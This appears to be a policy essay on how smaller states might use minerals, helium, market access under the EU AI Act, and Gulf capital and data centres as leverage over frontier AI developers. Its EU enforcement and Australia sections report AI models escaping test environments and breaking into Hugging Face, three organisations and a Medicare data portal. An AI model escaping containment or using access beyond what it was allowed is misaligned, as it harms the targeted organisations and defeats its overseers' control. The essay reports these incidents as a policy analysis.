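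In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, writes that South Korea responded by building up its own producers. South Korean chip production continued, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new South Korean president offered a settlement. The change of president probably explains the offer better than the controls do. Liu also says that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon for China, which suggests that South Korea could put some pressure on both developer states.

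### China's rare-earth controls

China gave the clearest recent example of a mineral cut-off influencing the US government when it withheld rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

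On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials were slow to grant them. In May, Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week because of a magnet shortage, and parts makers in Europe stopped some production lines.

The two governments cut most of their new tariffs on each other on 12 May, but magnets remained scarce. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts to China. After talks in London in June, China issued licences faster and the United States removed those restrictions. In July the United States also reversed a block on sales of the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for China. Lutnick said the reversal was part of the bargain over magnets.

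In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded on 9 October with controls on five more rare earths. It also planned to require licences for goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, much like the American foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would have reviewed sales for use in advanced chips case by case, so the rule could have directly affected AI hardware. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

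Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October, before the rule on foreign goods took effect. China suspended the October controls for a year, while the United States suspended its blacklist extension for a year and cut one of its tariffs by ten percentage points. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that a separate pause in China's restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States lasts until 27 January. The April 2025 licence requirement, which had stopped car plants, is still in force, according to Global Rift.

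The United States had other reasons to want a truce, including the cost of its own tariffs, but the matching one-year suspensions are good evidence that the controls won a concession. China's position also met both tests for a threat. Its magnet exports are worth only a few billion dollars a year, while the factories that need them produce goods worth far more. Replacing Chinese supplies also takes a long time. Japan lost them temporarily in 2010 and still bought about 60 per cent of its rare earths from China more than a decade later. China had also withstood American tariffs of 145 per cent that spring. Few non-developer states could have done so, and none of them controls as much of the rare-earth supply as China does.

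Carmakers, not AI developers, suffered most of the damage. A country can therefore put pressure on a developer state through any industry that state's government cares about, even one that doesn't supply AI. But China is itself a developer state, and it used the pressure to get lower tariffs and easier access to American technology. The return of the H20 gave Chinese developers more computing power.

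### Cobalt and nickel

The Democratic Republic of Congo and Indonesia control large shares of the world's cobalt and nickel too, but both wanted more income from them. In February 2025, when the cobalt price was at its lowest in years, Congo suspended all cobalt exports for four months, then extended the ban by three. In October it moved to quotas, which allow 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027, less than half of what its mines produced in 2024. The price had more than doubled by the end of 2025. Buyers used up stocks left over from the glut and bought cobalt from Indonesia, where it is a by-product of nickel. Some battery makers were already changing to designs without cobalt, and the higher price gave others a reason to follow.

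Indonesia acquired nickel smelters without having to persuade a great power. It banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 so that companies would process it there, and Chinese companies built the smelters. Indonesia's share of the world's mined nickel rose from about 30 per cent to 60 per cent. The European Union won a case against the ban at the World Trade Organization in 2022, but Indonesia appealed. The appeals court had no judges, and the ban remained. So much Indonesian nickel reached the market that prices fell and mines in Australia closed.

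Neither metal would give its owner much influence over AI computing. Advanced chips contain films of cobalt only a few nanometres thick, so a chipmaker could pay many times the present price with little effect on its costs. Most nickel goes into stainless steel. Congo or Indonesia could try China's method and apply pressure through other industries, such as batteries and jet engines. But Chinese companies would suffer first, because they refine most of Congo's cobalt and own much of Indonesia's smelting capacity. Congo also wants American support against rebels in its east and, like Taiwan and South Korea, has offered its resources in the hope of protection. In December 2025 it signed a partnership that favours American investors in its minerals, on the same day that it and Rwanda signed a peace accord in Washington.

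### The helium shortage of 2026

Helium has been an unplanned test of what happens when chipmakers lose a supplier. Chipmakers use it to carry heat away from wafers, and no other gas does this at an affordable price. Qatar produced about 30 per cent of the world's supply until the United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of Qatar, and its strikes damaged Qatari plants. Other suppliers then kept more helium for themselves. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China banned exports on 10 July (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

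Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it had taken nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Yet by mid-July, according to customs data, the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The change took less than five months. Buyers paid more, and the Japanese supplier Nippon Sanso raised its helium prices by over 30 per cent from July (Chiang, 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*).

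In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, said she had heard of no company closing a plant. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) also reports that one of three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, had limited its deliveries. SK Hynix had said in March that it had enough stock and suppliers to avoid almost any effect. It said this days into the war, but the factories' record since then supports the claim.

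Chipmakers had no substitute for helium, but they could buy it from producers outside Qatar. If they need a quarter of the world's helium, the 70 per cent that remained was still nearly three times their requirement, and they could outbid users for whom the gas matters less. The shortage does not show how they would manage if several large producers stopped supplying at once. The United States, already the largest producer, gained customers who now depend on it, and *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) identified this dependence as a separate danger. A Qatari embargo to promote AI safety would probably also have left a developer state with more of the supply than before.

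### Pax Silica

Washington has meanwhile tried to bring its suppliers into one group through Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. It began with a declaration on 12 December 2025. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain as signatories alongside the United States. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Although Taiwan makes most of the chips, it attended only as a guest.

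India joined early in 2026, and ten more countries signed at a second summit in June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission signed for the EU at the same summit, though France had at first objected. Brookings counts 24 signatories in all. They promise to coordinate on supply-chain security. The National (2026) describes one practical project, Pax Pass, for members that ship AI supplies through Panama.

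Under a declaration of this kind, each government keeps its own export laws, so South Korea could still refuse to sell memory and the Netherlands could still refuse to sell machines. The declaration makes refusing harder, however, because a member would break a public promise and the others would already have a forum for arranging replacements. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports a view of Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. In principle they could use such a club to demand safer AI, but the United States convenes it, and its main purpose is to compete with China.

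In June nearly three dozen countries also signed an American-backed declaration favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). A signatory that later withheld chips until developers accepted inspections would contradict its own stated policy.

The State Department may want to go further. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft letter telling 35 governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was an AI organisation that China had launched in July. Kazakhstan had joined both that organisation and Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, and its wording could also cover a group that the suppliers formed themselves. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send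 the letter.

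## Access to markets: the European Union's rules for general-purpose models

A country that supplies nothing AI developers need may still have leverage over them if they want to sell to its people. The European Union has about 450 million people, and since August 2025 it has set safety conditions for selling AI models there. These conditions address the dangers of the models themselves, unlike the bargaining over lithography machines, chips and rare earths.

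### How a rule on sales can change a model built abroad

The EU has no authority over a training run in Texas, but it can keep the finished model off its market. The developer can then follow the European rule everywhere, build a separate version for Europe, or stop selling there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the first outcome the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* explains two of her conditions for it. Companies must find it hard to move their sales elsewhere, and producing separately for Europe must cost more than applying the European standard to everything.

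Suppose EU rules require a safety measure that makes a model refuse more requests, and applying it worldwide would cost the developer €200 million a year in sales outside Europe. Training and testing a separate European model would cost €500 million a year, so the developer would apply the measure to everyone. If it could instead switch the measure on for European users alone, at a cost of €5 million, users elsewhere would get the model without it. If even the cheapest way to comply cost more than the developer earned in Europe, it would leave the European market.

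A developer can stockpile memory chips before a cut-off, but it has no similar way to prepare for losing customers. A sales rule also covers both American and Chinese developers if they do business in Europe, so the US government would have less reason to complain that it slows only one side than it would with a Dutch halt. But a developer can lose at most its European profit, and European users lose the model at the same time.

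### What the AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. All such developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate other models as having systemic risk.

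A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is building a systemic-risk model. It must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can also test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

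For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the largest fine would be €1.2 billion. If a fifth of its sales were in Europe, a withdrawal order would cost it €8 billion a year. Avoiding either loss could justify more testing or a delayed release. But neither would soon outweigh the risky step worth $300 billion in the first section's example, because lost European sales would take more than thirty years to reach that amount.

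### The Code of Practice

The Act says little about how a developer should test a model or when a risk is too high. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of systemic-risk models.

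A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. It gives the AI Office a report on each model before release. It also promises to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable, so a condition of sale also limits development. But the company decides what counts as acceptable. The deadlines for reporting incidents leave less room for judgement. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

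The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese developer is on the list, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code. According to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025), Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

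Companies that refused to sign the Code must still obey the Act and show their compliance by other means. Signing gives less legal protection than the Commission's encouragement might suggest. Schwab and colleagues point out that only a formal European technical standard can create a legal presumption that a developer complies, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has deleted the Commission's power to make a code valid for the whole industry, so the Code's detailed safety measures bind only the companies that signed.

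### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to comply with the model rules since 2 August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale into compliance. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, but it still treats technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", according to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

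The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

By September the Commission had two serious incidents to consider. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get "their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. *EU droht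 KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the first requests to leading developers included a question about whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape.

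Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission had obtained documents and made threats, but had not announced any fines or ordered any models off the market.

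The investigations may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on sale. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption could cover both incidents. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an agent that leaves a simulated test and attacks a real company does not fit neatly into either category. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

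If the lawyers are right, a developer could train a dangerous model and use it inside the company for months before the EU's safety duties applied. If the developer never sold the model in Europe, those duties might never apply. The EU would have the most control over the model's release, but by then the developer would already have made many of the decisions that create a loss-of-control risk.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to press difficult cases. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

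The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, did not change when enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models begins. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules will now apply from 2 August 2028. Developers of frontier models gained little from either delay, since most of the postponed duties fall on particular applications.

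### Whether European rules spread worldwide

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, describes a frontier developer's compliance team choosing whether to prepare safety documents for Europe alone or ones that regulators elsewhere would accept too. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his wider argument, Europe can't count on the Brussels effect because AI compliance is divisible. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, which left them little reason to run a weaker set elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full paperwork. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models if the EU's rules eventually require changes to the model itself.

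Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code already works this way and becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model, which would cost too much to customise for each market.

The contrast with data protection is weaker than Christoph's argument suggests. In 2018, just before the GDPR took effect, Facebook switched about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them beyond the law's reach. Microsoft responded to the same law by offering the main GDPR rights to customers worldwide.

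Whether an EU rule for AI also protects people outside the EU depends largely on the kind of safety measure it requires. If a developer removes material on dangerous viruses from its training data, every copy of the model lacks it, and a version that includes it would need a second training run. Protecting the model against theft also helps everyone, because a thief could use a stolen copy anywhere. But a filter that blocks dangerous answers usually runs alongside the model, so the developer can switch it on country by country.

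Testing under the European rules partly benefits other countries. If a developer discovers in a European test that its model can help make a weapon, it knows this about the model it sells in Brazil too, but European law doesn't require it to act on that knowledge there.

Developers' actions so far support Christoph more than Iradukunda. Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there in March 2023. OpenAI restored it four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data, but the underlying model was the same one Americans used.

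Other companies have kept products out of Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, four months after its release in Britain and the United States, because Ireland's data regulator had raised concerns. In 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama model that could interpret images, but the licence denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. Meta blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment. Apple held back its AI features until April 2025, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms.

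In each of these cases, the company delayed the product in Europe or withheld it there rather than change it for everyone. This shows that developers can do without European customers for a while. It is weaker evidence about whether a developer would train two models to avoid one safety measure, because the disputes concerned privacy and competition, and most of them came before the AI Act's model rules applied.

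The companies that signed the Code have safety frameworks that generally cover a model wherever it is sold. Iradukunda could point to these frameworks, but it is hard to credit the EU with them, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published theirs before the Code existed, and California law has required them since January 2026. Leicht doubts that the Code's reporting requirements add much to California's. The Commission describes its discussions with developers as a way to improve how they handle risk, but it has not named any model that a developer retrained as a result.

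### Rules in the other nineteen jurisdictions

A developer would have less reason to build a separate European model if other large markets had the same rules. Schwab and colleagues looked for such rules in their twenty jurisdictions, reading only the original texts of laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They split 101 relevant documents into individual provisions and sorted these by whether they dealt with assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning uses or capabilities, or reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

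Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study were in binding law, including six of the 136 on evaluation. According to its summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. Yet the detailed findings include Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding provision that applies to the company that built the model. Under that article, companies should try to have high-impact AI certified in advance, which may be why the summary leaves it out. South Korea's law does impose binding duties to assess and manage risk, but it does not name any catastrophic danger.

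Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the strongest technical expertise, but it tests models that companies choose to submit. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would impose binding evaluation duties on developers, but none has passed. Several countries have copied the EU's category of high-risk uses, but none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name.

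The researchers acknowledge that the EU scores high partly because they based their framework in part on the AI Act. They studied the text of the rules rather than how companies respond to them. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's low share of binding law probably understates the pressure on companies there. Even so, the EU is largely alone in threatening to close its market over model safety. Other countries could strengthen that threat by agreeing to close their markets too, and a proposed treaty would have them do so through import bans.

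### American retaliation

The US government has pressured the EU over its technology rules. In April 2025 the US mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. That August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. The chip threat was especially serious for Europe because its AI companies depend on American-designed processors.

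Trade investigations are a slower tool. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative can investigate a foreign practice and then impose tariffs. It opened an investigation into Brazil in July 2025, partly over the country's treatment of American social media companies. In September, Trump threatened the EU with one after it fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising. In December, days after the EU fined Musk's social network X €120 million, the Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral, SAP and Spotify among the possible targets.

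Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the EU's social media law, from entering the United States, along with four European campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Visa bans do not harm the EU economy, but they penalize individual officials for enforcing a law.

It is hard to tell how far US pressure weakened the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the delays that became the AI Omnibus. Days later US Commerce Secretary Lutnick offered lower steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. But European companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40, including ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that would have covered the model rules too. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses but began enforcing the model rules on schedule, so if the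 US mainly wanted to protect frontier developers, it got less than it wanted.

Leicht argues that rules from abroad work best while few politicians are watching, because mid-level officials can then agree on them and companies can get used to complying before opposition forms. He thinks the GDPR succeeded this way. AI is now too prominent for that, and he predicts that a developer that finds a European rule burdensome will ask the US administration to intervene. He considers the Code's safety chapter an effective way to put the Act into practice, but he doubts that enforcement will hold up once it starts to burden developers.

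The Commission's conduct since August is some evidence against Leicht's prediction. It sent its requests and threatened recalls while AI was a prominent political issue and American retaliation was an obvious possibility. The incidents may have helped, because a government can more easily defend an inquiry into a real break-in than one into a hypothetical danger. But answering questions is a very small burden for a developer. A large fine, or an order to keep a new model off the market, would test the prediction properly.

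### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the breach "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported in November that the government was planning tougher AI rules.

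The breach gave Australia a reason to act against a frontier developer, but the country has few legal means designed for doing so. Its general laws on privacy and computer crime apply to AI companies too. Schwab and colleagues found that its one binding rule on assessing systemic risk is an online safety standard that applies to suppliers of internet services, not to model developers. Its AI safety institute has no enforcement powers. More than half of the country's provisions on evaluation come from the state of New South Wales and govern how public agencies choose and use AI. Agencies there must ask whether a system would resist being shut down, which gives the state some influence as a customer.

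The EU was better placed than Australia when its incidents occurred, because its law was already in force. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Within three months the AI Office was demanding documents that the companies had not volunteered. Australia would first have to pass a law, which would give OpenAI time to lobby and the US government time to threaten tariffs.

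Australia's experience with other technology companies suggests how AI developers might respond to its demands. In 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week to resist a law that would make it pay publishers, and the government softened the law. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts. The platforms complied by closing accounts in Australia, while children elsewhere kept theirs. If Australia demanded stronger safeguards for Australian users, AI developers would probably comply in the same way, by making the change only in Australia. To change how OpenAI tests its agents in California, Australia would have to threaten to close its market, which has about one-sixteenth of the EU's population.

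## Money and data centres: the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have too few customers for developers to worry much about losing their markets. But they have capital, as well as land and power for data centres, and frontier developers need large amounts of all three. A Gulf government could refuse to invest in a developer, or to host its computers, until the developer accepted a safety condition.

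### Stakes in the developers

Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the UAE, invests in AI mainly through MGX, a firm launched in 2024 with the state fund Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 as founding partners. MGX holds shares in three rival American developers. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) lists four deals in the first five months of 2026, two of them with Anthropic. Qatar invests through the Qatar Investment Authority. Saudi Arabia's largest known stake came through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before Elon Musk merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX.

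The totals in the table cover all investors in each deal.

| Developer | Deal | Total | Main Gulf investors | Known Gulf contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | MGX | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | MGX (co-leader) | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | March 2024, resale of shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX | $884 million | Mubadala | About $500 million |
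| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | Qatar Investment Authority | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX (co-leader) | Hundreds of millions under discussion |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | MGX | Undisclosed |
| xAI | December 2024 | $6 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | Undisclosed |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Humain | $3 billion from Humain |

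EnterpriseAM calls the Qatari fund Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer before February 2026, which overlooks Mubadala's purchase two years earlier.

An investor can co-lead a round without supplying most of the money. Days before the February deal, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. If it put in $500 million, it supplied less than 2 per cent of the round.

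MGX's total holding in Anthropic is larger. On 19 November 2026, an MGX spokesperson put the unrealised gain on it at about $20 billion (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, 2026). Anthropic was then worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The gain alone equals 1.1 per cent of that value, so MGX must own somewhat more than 1 per cent of the company.

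MGX also manages money for others. Its first fund closed in July at $49 billion and drew interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026). The fund is equal to about 12 per cent of the $416.6 billion that AI companies raised in the first half of the year.

### Votes, board seats and conditions

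Large shareholders can sometimes change a company by voting or by electing directors, but Anthropic's founders have kept nearly all outside investors from doing so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and public shareholders divide the other 49.9 per cent. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google, which probably invested far more than any Gulf fund, hold shares with no vote.

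The other two developers, OpenAI and SpaceX, are no more open to influence from investors. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Musk controls SpaceX. Press reports of the Gulf investments mention no board seat or veto for the investors.

An investor without votes can still set conditions by contract. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A Gulf fund could do the same for safety, for example by promising $5 billion in five instalments, each payable only after an outside laboratory had tested the developer's newest model. Both sides could check whether the test had taken place.

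American law discourages foreign governments from making their investments depend on how a developer tests its models. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review and block foreign stakes in sensitive technology companies. A small stake is largely exempt if the investor gets no board seat, no secret technical information and no part in important decisions about the technology. A fund that set conditions on testing might lose that exemption.

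### Anthropic's need for Gulf money

In a leaked message from July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and he admitted that the money would enrich dictators. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that without it "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

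Amodei wanted the investment to be "purely financial", but he recognised that investors could gain leverage, and that a company hoping for money in later rounds would give them "soft power" (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). He was defending an unpopular decision, so he had some reason to overstate the need for the money. Even so, his message is the best evidence that a Gulf fund could once have obtained something from a developer by asking.

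That need shrank quickly. Four American investment firms led the $65 billion round of May 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). In November the company sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, for about $81 billion, which was more than MGX's entire fund. The filing also let existing shareholders sell, so Anthropic may not have received all of it. Investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, worth well over $500 billion. Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order, but if Abu Dhabi had cancelled a $10 billion order, the total would have fallen by less than 2 per cent.

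When an investor pulls out, a developer loses only the difference between the price that investor would have paid and the price the next one will pay. If MGX had walked out of the May round and the remaining investors had paid 2 per cent less per share, Anthropic would have had to sell an extra 0.13 per cent of the company, worth about $1.2 billion, to raise the same $65 billion. If MGX had never invested in Anthropic, it would have missed a gain of $20 billion. Withholding its money would therefore have cost Abu Dhabi much more than it would have cost Anthropic.

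The balance of leverage could change again if share prices fell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, count $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Revenue will have to cover most of these commitments. If it falls short while the stock market is weak, few investors other than sovereign funds could make up the difference.

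Abu Dhabi has had bargaining power over a large foreign company before. In November 2007, as losses on American mortgages spread, its oldest sovereign fund put $7.5 billion into Citigroup. The fund used its bargaining power to obtain interest of 11 per cent a year rather than to ask the bank to take less risk, and it accepted that it would have no board seat or role in management.

### Stargate UAE and the Saudi projects

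The plans for Gulf data centres date from President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 leads the project and is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle to operate. At full size, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's present power demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

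Far less capacity is ready than is planned. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished two halls with 200 megawatts of capacity, or 4 per cent of the plan, and that engineers are preparing them for use. In Saudi Arabia, Humain plans more than six gigawatts and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). Humain and xAI agreed in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data centre there.

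These buildings are not much use without American chips. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) recounts that Trump cancelled a Biden-era framework of limits on chip exports on the day he landed in Riyadh, and replaced it with separate deals. The deal with the UAE would let it import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). News reports at the time said G42 would receive a fifth of them and American companies operating in the UAE would receive the rest. An advanced chip draws roughly two kilowatts including cooling, so a five-gigawatt campus would hold about 2.5 million chips, or five years of deliveries at that rate.

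Washington has released the chips in much smaller batches. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips if they met security and reporting requirements. That many chips would use about 70 megawatts. The UAE also had to promise to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home, and to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones.

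### The obsolescing bargain

Host governments have often gained power over foreign companies after construction. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. To attract a foreign company to build a mine or an oil field, the government offers low taxes and few rules. Once the project is built, the company can't move it, and the government has learned more about the business. The government can then raise taxes or demand a share of the ownership, and the company will usually accept rather than abandon the project.

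Saudi Arabia did this with oil. Four American companies owned Aramco, which produced almost all of the kingdom's oil. The Saudi government bought 25 per cent of it in 1973, raised its share to 60 per cent the next year and owned all of it by 1980.

G42 and its Emirati partners are paying for much of the infrastructure that cannot be moved, including the buildings and the power supply, so Abu Dhabi would be left with an empty campus if the Americans pulled out. Unlike a company developing an oil field, OpenAI therefore does not become more dependent on its host's goodwill as it occupies more halls, which leaves the UAE poorly placed to add safety conditions later.

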